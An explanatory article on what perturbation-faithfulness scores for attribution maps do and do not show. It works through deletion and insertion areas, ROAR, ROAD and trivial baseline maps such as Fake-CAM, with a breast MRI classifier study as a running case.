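# What a high perturbation-faithfulness score does and does not show about an attribution map

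## Attribution maps, removal scores and four different claims

An attribution map assigns a number to each part of a machine-learning model's input, such as each pixel or square patch of a photograph, or each word of a sentence. The number is meant to measure how much that part mattered for the model's output. Maps of photographs usually show the numbers as colours, with red for the highest, so people also call them heat maps or saliency maps. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two typical uses: a clinician checks whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer looks for the misleading cue behind a wrong prediction.

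The numbers come from an attribution method, which takes a trained model and one input and returns a map. Dozens of methods exist, and they often disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two maps of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both maps rank the parts in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

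Looking at attribution maps does not settle a disagreement between them, because nobody knows in advance which parts of the input the model used. Researchers therefore test a map by removing the parts it ranks highest, running the model again and measuring how far the output falls. The result is called a perturbation-faithfulness score, or removal score for short. It takes little compute and needs no human judges, but people can easily take a high score as evidence of much more than it measures.

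### Nine attribution methods

Many methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input value changes slightly. The Gradient method uses this rate as the attribution of each input value. Gradient times Input multiplies the rate by the input value itself, so a pixel with the value zero gets an attribution of zero. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the input, each with different random noise added. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input, such as an all-black image, to the real input, and multiplies this average by the difference between the two inputs.

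That last average matters where a model's output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey use the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises from 0 to 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but the curve is nearly flat at x = 1, where the gradient is only 0.034. Gradient therefore makes the input look almost irrelevant, while Integrated Gradients, with 0 as its reference, returns the full increase of 0.993.

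Other methods alter the signal as it travels back through the layers of a neural network. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at the network's ReLU units, which let positive signals through and block negative ones. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output value and divides it among the units of each earlier layer, keeping the total constant, until it reaches the input. Grad-CAM goes back only to the last convolutional layer, where an image network has a coarse grid of detected features. It weights each feature by its average gradient, adds them up and keeps the positive part.

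Occlusion and SHAP don't need gradients. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how far the output falls. SHAP estimates the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in output when a part is added to those already present, over all the orders in which the parts could be added. Calculating this exactly for an input with d parts takes 2^d evaluations, so most practical versions estimate it from a sample.

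### The removal scores

In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's output on the input x. For a classifier, this is usually the probability of the class it predicted for the intact input. The attribution map is φ, and φᵢ is the number it assigns to part i of the input. An experimenter can remove a word from a text by deleting it, but an image network needs a value for every pixel, so the experimenter has to fill in the removed pixels with something such as black, a blur or an average colour. This choice can change which attribution method scores best.

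Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the two scores that are now standard for images. Until then, researchers had mostly compared maps with boxes that people had drawn around the objects. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that a classifier may recognize a car partly by the road under it, and that a map which correctly marked the road would then lose points. Their alternative leaves people out. Starting with the part that the map ranks highest, the experimenter removes one part after another, runs the model each time and plots the output against the fraction removed. This is the deletion curve. The insertion curve runs the other way, from a blank or blurred image to the complete one, and restores the highest-ranked parts first. Each score is the area under its curve:

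deletion area = ∫₀¹ f(x with the top fraction t removed) dt

insertion area = ∫₀¹ f(x with only the top fraction t restored) dt

A low deletion area is good because it means the output collapsed early, and a high insertion area is good because it means the output recovered early. In their own tests, Petsiuk and colleagues deleted pixels by setting them to a constant value. For insertion they started from a blurred image, because a shape cut out against a plain background can look like an object.

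Deletion and insertion use only the order in which a map ranks patches, not the sizes of its values. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) showed this in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* by rescaling one map's values so that the bright region shrank step by step. The four resulting maps look quite different but have identical deletion and insertion areas. Gomez and colleagues then tested whether brighter patches have proportionately larger effects, which the areas do not measure. For five attribution methods on a classifier of bird photographs, they correlated each patch's attribution with the change in output at the step that masked or revealed it. The correlations were between 0.32 and 0.57 for masking and between −0.12 and −0.04 for revealing. Even when a map has a good deletion or insertion area, then, the fact that one patch is twice as bright as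 another is weak evidence that it mattered twice as much.

For text, the usual pair of scores comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets. Let R be the set of top-ranked words:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's confidence fell when the words were removed. Sufficiency should be low, which means the model's confidence held up when it was given only those words. The name is misleading, since a high "sufficiency" means that the words were insufficient. To set the number of words in R, DeYoung and colleagues either take the average number that human annotators marked in the dataset, or compute the score for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words and average the results.

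They also report scores for maps of random numbers, without which the other scores are hard to interpret. On movie reviews, random maps reached a comprehensiveness of 0.058. A method called LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text, reached 0.187. This is about three times the random score, though it looks small on its own.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the map only to choose which words to remove or keep. At a single cut-off, they ignore the order within the chosen set. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, point out that two maps that both select "like" and "movie" but rank them differently get the same scores. They propose a soft version of each metric, which blanks out a share of each word's internal vector in proportion to its attribution. To compare the versions,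 they counted how often a real method's map scored better than a random one. This happened in 39 percent of cases with a normalized form of comprehensiveness and 53 percent with its soft version; for sufficiency, the figures were 35 and 46 percent. Their formula counts ties as failures, which may partly explain why most of these figures are below 50 percent. Even so, the results give little reason to trust a single score on a single sentence.

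Two further scores do use the sizes of the attributions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat the map as a forecast. If I is the amount that the experimenter subtracts from the input, then the forecast change in output is the sum of Iᵢφᵢ over all parts, and infidelity is the average squared error of the forecast over many choices of I:

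infidelity = average over I of ( Σ Iᵢφᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

A lower score is better, and zero means a perfect prediction. The formula takes attributions per unit of input, such as those from Gradient. Yeh and colleagues warn against comparing these directly with attributions that already include the input's value, such as those from Gradient times Input.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a correlation instead of a squared error. They draw random sets S of parts, all of the same size, and replace the parts in each set:

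faithfulness correlation = correlation over S of ( Σ φᵢ for i in S , f(x) − f(x with S replaced) )

High is good and 1 is the maximum. Multiplying the whole map by ten leaves the correlation where it was, whereas the infidelity changes.

Yeh and colleagues also prove that which map has the lowest infidelity depends on the choice of I. If the experimenter changes one value at a time by a tiny amount, the best possible map is the one that Gradient returns. If the experimenter sets one part at a time to zero, occlusion gives the best map, once its attributions are in the right units. If the experimenter zeroes larger sets of parts with a particular weighting, the Shapley value gives the best map. A method can therefore score better than others partly because the test removes things in the same way as the method does.

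### A linear example

A model with three inputs is enough to see all six scores at work. Let

f = 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c

and let the input be (1, 1, 1), so that the output is 1. Removal sets an input to 0. The obvious map is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and with zero as the reference Gradient, Gradient times Input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and SHAP all return it.

Removing a, then b, then c gives the outputs 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. Straight lines between these points make three strips, each one third wide, with average heights of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. The deletion area is (0.7 + 0.25 + 0.05)/3 = 0.33. In the reverse order the outputs are 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, and the area is (0.95 + 0.75 + 0.3)/3 = 0.67. The average area over all six orders is 0.5, since the areas of any order and its reverse add up to 1.

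So 0.33 is the best score any map of this model can achieve, and the informative quantity is a score's distance from 0.5. The maximum distance depends on the model. If the three weights were equal, every order would give 0.5, and a perfectly accurate map would score no better than a random one.

In the map (100, 2, 1), input a's attribution is fifty times b's, although a contributes only twice as much as b. But this map ranks the inputs in the same order as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so the two maps have the same deletion area. The table adds a third map, (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), which reverses the order. In the table, comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the top-ranked input, and the last two scores remove one input at a time.

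| Score | Good value | Uses | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (100, 2, 1) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | low | ranking only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Insertion area | high | ranking only | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Comprehensiveness | high | ranking only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Sufficiency | low | ranking only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Infidelity | low | sizes | 0 | 3,295 | 0.17 |
| Faithfulness correlation | high | sizes, up to a common factor | 1 | 0.92 | −0.97 |

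Four of the scores do not distinguish the accurate map from the greatly exaggerated one. Infidelity does, but it also ranks the backwards map far above the exaggerated map, while the other five scores rank the backwards map below it. Shanklin and colleagues show that such disagreements extend beyond this example. For any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, there is a model and a pair of explanations that the two scores rank in opposite orders. We cannot say which map is "more faithful" until we specify what the map is supposed to get right.

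### Four claims under one word

Researchers use the word "faithful" for all of these scores and for much else. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in the widely cited opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Bhatt and colleagues, whose score is a correlation between attributions and drops in output, write that faithfulness in their sense demonstrates which features the model uses. DeYoung and colleagues are more cautious and call the measurement of faithfulness an open question. These uses of the word cover at least four claims, and one can be true of a map without the others being true.

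The most modest claim, agreement with output changes, is that the output moves as one would expect from the map when someone removes or restores parts of the input. Removal scores test this claim directly, but a photograph with black squares in it is unlike anything in the training data. Gomez and colleagues compared a network's internal representations of 100 progressively masked bird photographs with those of 500 intact ones. By the time 40 percent of an image was masked, its representation was already far from those of the intact photographs. A good score may therefore describe how the model treats masked photographs better than how it treats intact ones.

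A much stronger claim is that the map identifies the mechanism, meaning the internal steps by which the model turns this input into this output. Shanklin and colleagues mention in passing that an explanation can be called faithful because the model's internal computation runs through it, or because removing what it names lowers the model's score. Inferring the first kind of faithfulness from the second requires extra assumptions, and Jacovi and Goldberg spell out those that researchers tend to leave unstated. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Another, which underlies removal tests in particular, is that the parts of the input contribute independently. The linear model above satisfies this independence assumption exactly, but there is no general reason to expect a deep network to do so, and Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse the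 assumption.

Researchers test claims about mechanism on models whose relevant inputs they know beforehand. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes two ways to arrange this. Arras and colleagues built a fully synthetic task whose construction determines the right attribution. Bastings and colleagues planted misleading cues in real datasets and checked whether the maps picked them out. They found that the results depended on the model and the task, so a method that passes on a planted cue may still fail on the model someone wants to understand.

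Another claim is that the map depends on the model's learned parameters. A model's knowledge is in its trained weights, so a map that would look the same without them cannot show what the model learned. The parameter randomization test replaces the weights with random numbers and checks whether the map changes. Guided Backpropagation, for example, largely fails this test. Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient, which seems right, because a map may change with the weights and still be wrong about them.

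Finally, people may mean that the map is useful. Maps are useful to the extent that they help people do a stated task better, which researchers can test by comparing how well people do with and without them. The task might be to predict the model's answers on new inputs or to spot its mistakes. How much the maps help may differ between these tasks, and between experts and novices.

### Faithful and plausible

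None of the four claims is about whether a map looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg call that property plausibility, meaning how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and their main complaint is that researchers keep confusing it with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but does not reflect how the model reached its prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

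On movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that the maps that looked more sensible to people were the ones whose top words mattered less to the output. They compared attention maps and LIME maps with the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. Attention maps use attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word influences a language model's internal summary of the text. These maps agreed with the annotators far better than LIME did, scoring 0.417 against 0.280, while random maps scored 0.259. But LIME had the higher comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129, meaning that removing its top words changed the output more.

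An attribution map can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the rest, so their decisions improve, even though the highlights are random with respect to what the model did. Any link between how good the maps look and how often the model is right, even a weaker one, would have some of the same effect. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on users' performance or on human judgements of the maps, since people who could tell whether a map was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the map.

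## Seven heat-map methods on a breast MRI classifier

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven attribution methods on a network that classifies MRI scans of single breasts as no lesion, benign or malignant. They used 1,022 scans from a public dataset, split by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing.

The network is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and applies attention weights to them, as a language model does to words. An MRI scan is a stack of slices, so one transformer processes each slice and another combines the results. The classifier is mediocre, with an accuracy of 0.57 on the test scans, and it caught only 53 percent of the malignant cases. A map can still correctly describe how a poor model behaves, so the low accuracy doesn't invalidate the experiment, but Poolpol and colleagues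 acknowledge that the methods might rank differently on a better model.

Two of the seven methods, Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout, use only the attention weights, so they give the same map for every class. The other five use the gradient of one class's output, so each class gets its own map. Two of these five are Grad-CAM and its variant HiResCAM, which multiplies each feature by its own gradient instead of an average one. The other three, Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR, combine gradients with attention weights in different ways.

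Poolpol and colleagues used four methods to remove patches in steps of 5 percent. Three replaced the patch's values. "Black" and "white" patches were set to ten standard deviations below and above the average, outside the range of the test scans, and a milder option used the lowest value in the same image. The fourth method, attention masking, removed the patch from the computation by stopping the rest of the network from attending to it.

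### Deletion areas under four removal procedures

The table lists the deletion areas, where lower is better, for a random order and four of the methods that produce a map per class.

| Order of removal | Black | Lowest value in image | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
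| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With attention masking, Grad-CAM scores 0.336 against 0.512 for a random order, and the 95 percent confidence intervals are far apart (0.314 to 0.358 and 0.479 to 0.546). With black patches, it scores 0.347 against 0.355, and the intervals overlap. Grad-CAM's score hardly differs between the two procedures, but the random score falls with black patches because placing them at random lowers the classifier's confidence almost as fast as placing them over the regions Grad-CAM marks. Anyone who saw only the two Grad-CAM scores would take them for equally good evidence.

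Overlapping intervals do not prove that Grad-CAM is useless with black patches. All the methods were run on the same scans, so a scan-by-scan comparison would be more sensitive. Poolpol and colleagues also averaged the interval bounds of the three classes, which makes the intervals wider than necessary. Still, a gap of 0.008 is much smaller than one of 0.176.

Attention masking lowers this classifier's confidence faster, on average, when it removes patches from these 116 scans in Grad-CAM's order than when it removes them in random order. This finding is specific to the model, output, removal procedure and set of scans. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, similarly treat removal scores as complementary evidence about what a model relies on, because a different replacement value, region or order can change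 the outcome.

Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout both score 0.336, yet their maps look noticeably different on scans without a lesion. In the malignant example that Poolpol and colleagues show, all the class-specific methods highlight the lesion, although their scores over the test set differ widely.

The removal scores also do not always agree with each other. Grad-SAM clearly beats a random order on deletion, but its insertion area is 0.525 against 0.505 for random, and the intervals overlap. Grad-CAM does well on both, with an insertion area of 0.637. Over the first 30 percent of patches removed, however, Gradient Attention Rollout scores slightly better than Grad-CAM, at 0.110 against 0.117 (lower is better).

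### One map for all classes

Comparing Grad-CAM with plain attention maps is not quite fair, because Grad-CAM is given the class to explain. Poolpol and colleagues therefore made a version of each gradient-based method that averages its maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, and its interval overlaps the random one. Gradient Attention Rollout rose from 0.336 to 0.409, about level with Last-layer Attention at 0.407.

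So Grad-CAM's success seems to come much more from information about what separates one class from the others than from information about which parts of the scan matter in general. But the averaged versions also use absolute gradients, which count evidence both for and against a class, whereas the ordinary versions discard negative values. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the worse results came from averaging and how much from using absolute gradients.

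### Unfamiliar inputs

An older experiment shows why black patches can be so destructive wherever they land. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) took a network that classified ImageNet photographs with 76.68 percent accuracy. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent.

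The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to name the object, but the original network could not use it because it had never been trained on such images. A fall in output after removal has two possible causes. The model may have lost something it relied on, or the input may be too unfamiliar for the model to work properly. Comparing a map with a random removal order helps, since both create unfamiliar inputs, but it does not eliminate the problem, because scattered holes and one large hole may disturb a network to different degrees even when they cover the same area.

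Attention masking avoids the strange pixel values, which is a good reason to prefer it. But the input probably still differs somewhat from the scans the model was trained on, since an ordinary breast scan isn't missing half its patches.

### How the replacement value picks the winner

The replacement value can also favour particular methods. If the experimenter blackens pixels and Integrated Gradients uses its usual all-black reference, both the test and the method compare the original pixels with black. Blackening pixels that are already black changes nothing, so the test cannot measure their importance. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows* (2026) avoids this overlap by filling removed pixels with the dataset's average colour.

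Even in a linear model, the choice of perturbation can change which method scores best. For f = 3a + b with a = 1 and b = 5, the output is 8. Setting b to zero lowers the output by 5 and setting a to zero lowers it by 3, so the best deletion order starts with b. Gradient times Input gives this order, with attributions of 3 for a and 5 for b. If the experimenter instead lowers each value by 0.5, the output falls by 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b, so the best order starts with a. Gradient gives this order, with attributions of 3 for a and 1 for b.

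In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove the general result that, in any linear model, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all reach the lowest possible deletion area when inputs are replaced with zero. They also claim that Gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when removal means adding random noise between 0 and 1, but the proof of this claim contains a sign error. Such noise raises the inputs on average, so starting with the largest weight gives the highest deletion area, not the lowest. The claim would be true of noise that lowers the inputs. Their broader point still holds, because the best order depends on the weights alone under noise, but on the weights multiplied by the input values under replacement with zero.

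Picard and colleagues found the same instability in a real network. On a standard ImageNet classifier, they compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using replacement values that included noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed a great deal with the replacement value. Insertion gave much steadier rankings, but they argue that it should be trusted less. They measured how unfamiliar each partly restored image was by comparing the network's internal representation of it with that of the nearest training image. About 80 percent of the insertion area came from highly unfamiliar images, while most of the deletion area came from fairly ordinary ones. Insertion starts from an image with nothing in it, so the methods that score best may simply be those that restore recognizable input soonest.

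A good replacement value would remove the information in a region while keeping the image familiar to the network. Picard and colleagues found that the usual choices did not do both well. Those that lowered the network's outputs most also pushed the images furthest from the training data. The network also often gave a confident classification to an image made entirely of the replacement value, which should have provided no evidence for any class.

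Filling the hole with realistic content from an image generator can put back what the experimenter meant to take out. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. If a map correctly marks the snow, the experimenter removes it, but the generator paints in new snow. The classifier's output doesn't change, so the correct map gets a bad score.

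Their own solution is to compute a separate replacement image for each model, chosen to bring the signals reaching the model's last layer close to zero. This gave a better compromise than the other options they tested. But the computation is not guaranteed to find the best such image, and the result varies greatly from model to model.

Some researchers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area, but Picard and colleagues found that the ranking by this difference still changed with the replacement value. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which presents a method for optimizing these areas directly, also uses the difference but reports how it varies with the way pixels are perturbed.

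### Real maps, random maps and single images

In the breast MRI study, black patches almost erased the difference between real maps and a random order. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) found in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* that this is common. They tested three ways of removing pixels on four image classifiers. For each combination, they rescaled the attribution methods' scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured how far the average score was from that of a random order.

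Filling the pixels with the average colour gave a distance of 0.07 for AlexNet, 0.10 for VGG and 0.22 for ResNet-50. For a vision transformer, the distance was 0.54 with this method but only 0.19 when the pixels were deleted. The same model can therefore show a large or small distance depending on how the pixels are removed.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different test. An image generator repaints the highest-ranked patches to look like the model's second-choice class, and the map scores well if the model switches to that class. Under this test, the distance from random was between 0.49 and 0.69 on all four models. But the test measures whether the marked region is a good place to paint convincing evidence for the rival class. An empty stretch of background might be an excellent place to paint a cat even if it played no part in the model's recognition of a dog. The test includes a weighting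 meant to check that the new prediction rests on suitable regions, but it computes this weighting with the same attribution method it is grading.

In a small user study, people mostly preferred the maps that this test ranked first. Cohen and colleagues treat this as support for the test, but it is evidence that the maps are plausible, not that they are faithful.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues had already questioned the reliability of removal scores in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). They used statistics from psychological testing to check whether the scores rank attribution methods consistently. They compared four methods and an edge detector, which marks outlines in the image without using the model. Their classifier sorted small photographs into ten classes, and they ran it on 10,000 test images.

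Tomsett and colleagues ranked the methods for each image and then computed Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it dropped to 0.37 when they left out the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently. The method with the best average score may therefore rank lower on a particular image. Likewise, a narrow confidence interval around an average over 116 breast MRI patients doesn't show how well Grad-CAM's map fits a new patient's scan.

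The order of removal also mattered. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels first, Gradient times Input and SHAP did best. When they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, which should barely change the output if the map is good, the edge detector was among the best and Gradient times Input came last. They suggest the edge detector did well because it gives low values to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those areas with an average colour has little effect on the output.

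Scores from different tests of the same map also agreed poorly. The correlation between a single-pixel test and the test that removes the highest-ranked pixels in sequence was between 0.00 and 0.34, depending on the attribution method. Tomsett and colleagues note that they studied one model and one task, so their results show only that removal scores can be unreliable. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) addresses such inconsistency with Meta-Rank, a benchmark that compares attribution methods across many settings. This should give a more stable ranking of methods, but a clinician cannot use that ranking to determine whether a particular map is right.

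### Retraining after removal

If the problem is that the model has never been trained on damaged images, an obvious fix is to train it on some. Hooker and colleagues did this in a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute a map for every image in the training and test sets, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, train a new network from scratch and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. Low accuracy is good, because it means the method gave high ranks to pixels the new network needed.

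Hooker and colleagues showed the benefit of retraining on a small artificial dataset with 16 inputs, only 4 of which carried information about the answer. They graded the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it did not change until all 12 useless inputs had been removed.

On three large collections of photographs, the popular methods Gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than a random choice of pixels. A version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them did far better, as did VarGrad, which takes their variance.

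The maps that scored poorly may still have been right about the original network. Suppose a network identifies birds by their beaks alone, and a map correctly marks the beaks. A new network trained on the same photographs with the beaks removed may learn to use the wings. Accuracy would then hardly fall, and the correct map would get a poor score. ROAR measures whether the remaining pixels are enough for a new network to learn the task, which depends on the data as much as on any model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one that produced the maps. *GANMEX* (2020) goes a little further and describes the ROAR score as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

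ROAR also scores a method over a whole dataset, not a single map. It takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each.

### Replacement that is harder to detect

Retraining introduces its own problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the holes. For example, if the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of the picture, and the map marks the object correctly, removing the marked area leaves a grey hole on the same side. The retrained network can then get the answer from the position of the hole.

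Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that this happens with real maps. They trained a network only on black-and-white images showing which pixels had been removed from small photographs. With the images from one method, the network named the object correctly almost 80 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full photographs.

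Their repair, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes harder to find. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one), plus a little random noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. This fills the hole with a smooth transition between its edges, and a network trained to spot replaced pixels makes many more mistakes than it does when they are filled with a fixed colour.

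This made the rankings of methods much more consistent. With a fixed colour and retraining, the ranking from removing the highest-ranked pixels first had a correlation of −0.01 with the ranking from removing the lowest-ranked first. With the new replacement, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also no longer made much difference, as the rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 for one order of removal and 0.94 for the other. Rong and colleagues therefore skip retraining, which cuts the time for grading one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

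Without retraining, the test applies to the original model, which is a real advantage over ROAR. But it still does not quite answer the question people usually have in mind. Filling a hole from its surroundings removes only the information that the surroundings do not predict. If a model relies on a broad patch of snow and some snow remains around the hole, the fill restores much of the evidence. Agreement between two orders of removal does not prove correctness either. Rong and colleagues note that perfect agreement might not be desirable, since one method may be better at finding irrelevant pixels and another at finding relevant ones.

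ROAD is now a common choice. *H-Sets* (2026) uses it because ordinary deletion and insertion create unfamiliar inputs and ROAR takes a lot of compute. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) reports it alongside the areas under the ordinary deletion and insertion curves, and describes it as a way to reduce some of the artifacts of removal. ROAD is less useful outside image analysis because, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out, it averages neighbouring pixels, which tend to be alike.

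### Blurred maps score better

The shape of the removed region also affects the score, and neither repair corrects for this. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing random pixels from photographs of birds. One removed pixels scattered over the image, and the other removed a single randomly chosen rectangle of the same total size. When half of each image was removed, retrained networks reached an accuracy of 71 percent with scattered pixels and 28 percent with rectangles. ROAR treats a larger drop in accuracy as evidence of a better explanation, so the rectangles would score far better, even though neither method used any information about a model.

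The same effect can improve the scores of real maps. Song and colleagues blurred existing maps with a standard filter that has no access to the model or the image, so it cannot add information about either. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. They also prove that a map can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the model. In their example, an image has two pixels and its correct label is the value of the first. The original map varies with the model and sometimes marks the wrong pixel. A processed version marks the first pixel every time, whatever the model does, and it scores better because removing that pixel always removes the information that determines the label.

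The shape of the removed regions may explain part of the gap between 0.336 and 0.512 in the breast MRI study. Removing patches in random order leaves scattered holes, whereas following a smooth map such as Grad-CAM's tends to remove connected regions. Song and colleagues used photographs and retrained networks, so the effect may be smaller or absent when a fixed transformer skips patches. Two controls would settle the question: removing random connected regions of each scan, and removing patches according to a different patient's map. Poolpol and colleagues report neither, so it is unknown how much, if any, of Grad-CAM's lead comes from the shape of the removed regions rather than their location.

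## Maps designed to maximize the score

Blurring a map can improve its removal score without adding information about the model. People can also design a map, or even a model, to get a high score.

### Fake-CAM and HalfCAM

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built a worthless map on purpose. It has the value 1 at every pixel except the top-left one, where it has the value 0. They named it Fake-CAM, after the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM, and graded it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with two scores that are popular for this family. For both scores, the experimenter multiplies the image by the map, pixel by pixel, so that regions with low attributions go dark. If y is the model's confidence on the full image and o its confidence on the multiplied image, then

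average drop = average over images of 100 · max(0, y − o) / y

average increase = percentage of images for which o > y

A lower average drop and a higher average increase are better. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.15, against 66.42 for Grad-CAM and 26.13 for Score-CAM, the best of the real methods. Its average increase was 45.51, against 5.92 for Grad-CAM and 24.75 for Score-CAM. Fake-CAM had the lowest average drop on all six networks in the study. Poppi and colleagues write that it also had the best average increase on all six, but in their results Score-CAM had a higher average increase on two of them.

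Fake-CAM does well because neither score penalizes a map for leaving the image almost intact. Average increase also counts every increase equally, whatever its size. Blanking one corner pixel moves the confidence slightly up or down, so an increase for nearly half the images is unsurprising.

Deletion area is useful for detecting Fake-CAM. Almost every pixel in a Fake-CAM map is tied, so the map gives no useful order for removing them. On VGG-16, its deletion area was 0.33, compared with 0.11 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). Insertion area was less useful, since Fake-CAM scored 0.36 on the same network and Grad-CAM scored 0.20 (higher is better).

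Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined score, ADCC, which is the harmonic mean of three quantities: 1 minus the average drop, 1 minus the map's complexity, and the map's coherency. Complexity is the average of the map's values, and coherency is the correlation between the map and a new map computed from the image multiplied by the original map. A harmonic mean is close to zero if any of its terms is. Fake-CAM's complexity is almost 1, so its ADCC on VGG-16 was 0.0001, compared with 0.54 for Grad-CAM.

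A slightly less trivial map gets around ADCC. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, tested HalfCAM, which has the value 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel with the value 0 and one with the value 1. Multiplying an image by it only halves the brightness, which many classifiers tolerate. The complexity is 0.5, and the coherency is 1 because the map never changes. If the average drop is 10 percent, then

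ADCC = 3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.9) = 0.73

The real methods that Poppi and colleagues tested on ResNet-18 scored between 0.70 and 0.77. Domeniconi and colleagues tested HalfCAM on four networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that its average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods. However, HalfCAM, random numbers and a map of ones with a single zero all scored low on ROAD. Their version of ROAD compares the effect of removing the lowest-ranked pixels first with that of removing the highest-ranked first, and the two effects differ little if the ranking is meaningless.

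They then replaced the average drop in ADCC with ROAD and called the result ARCC. ARCC also gave the trivial maps low scores, but it can still change when the order of the pixels stays the same. When they took the eighth root of every value in one map, the ROAD score did not change, but ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. They consider this an advantage, because ARCC penalizes maps that highlight too much of the image. But someone who started with the second map could raise its ARCC by 0.20 by raising every value to the eighth power, without learning anything about which pixels matter more.

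### Training a network to produce high-scoring maps

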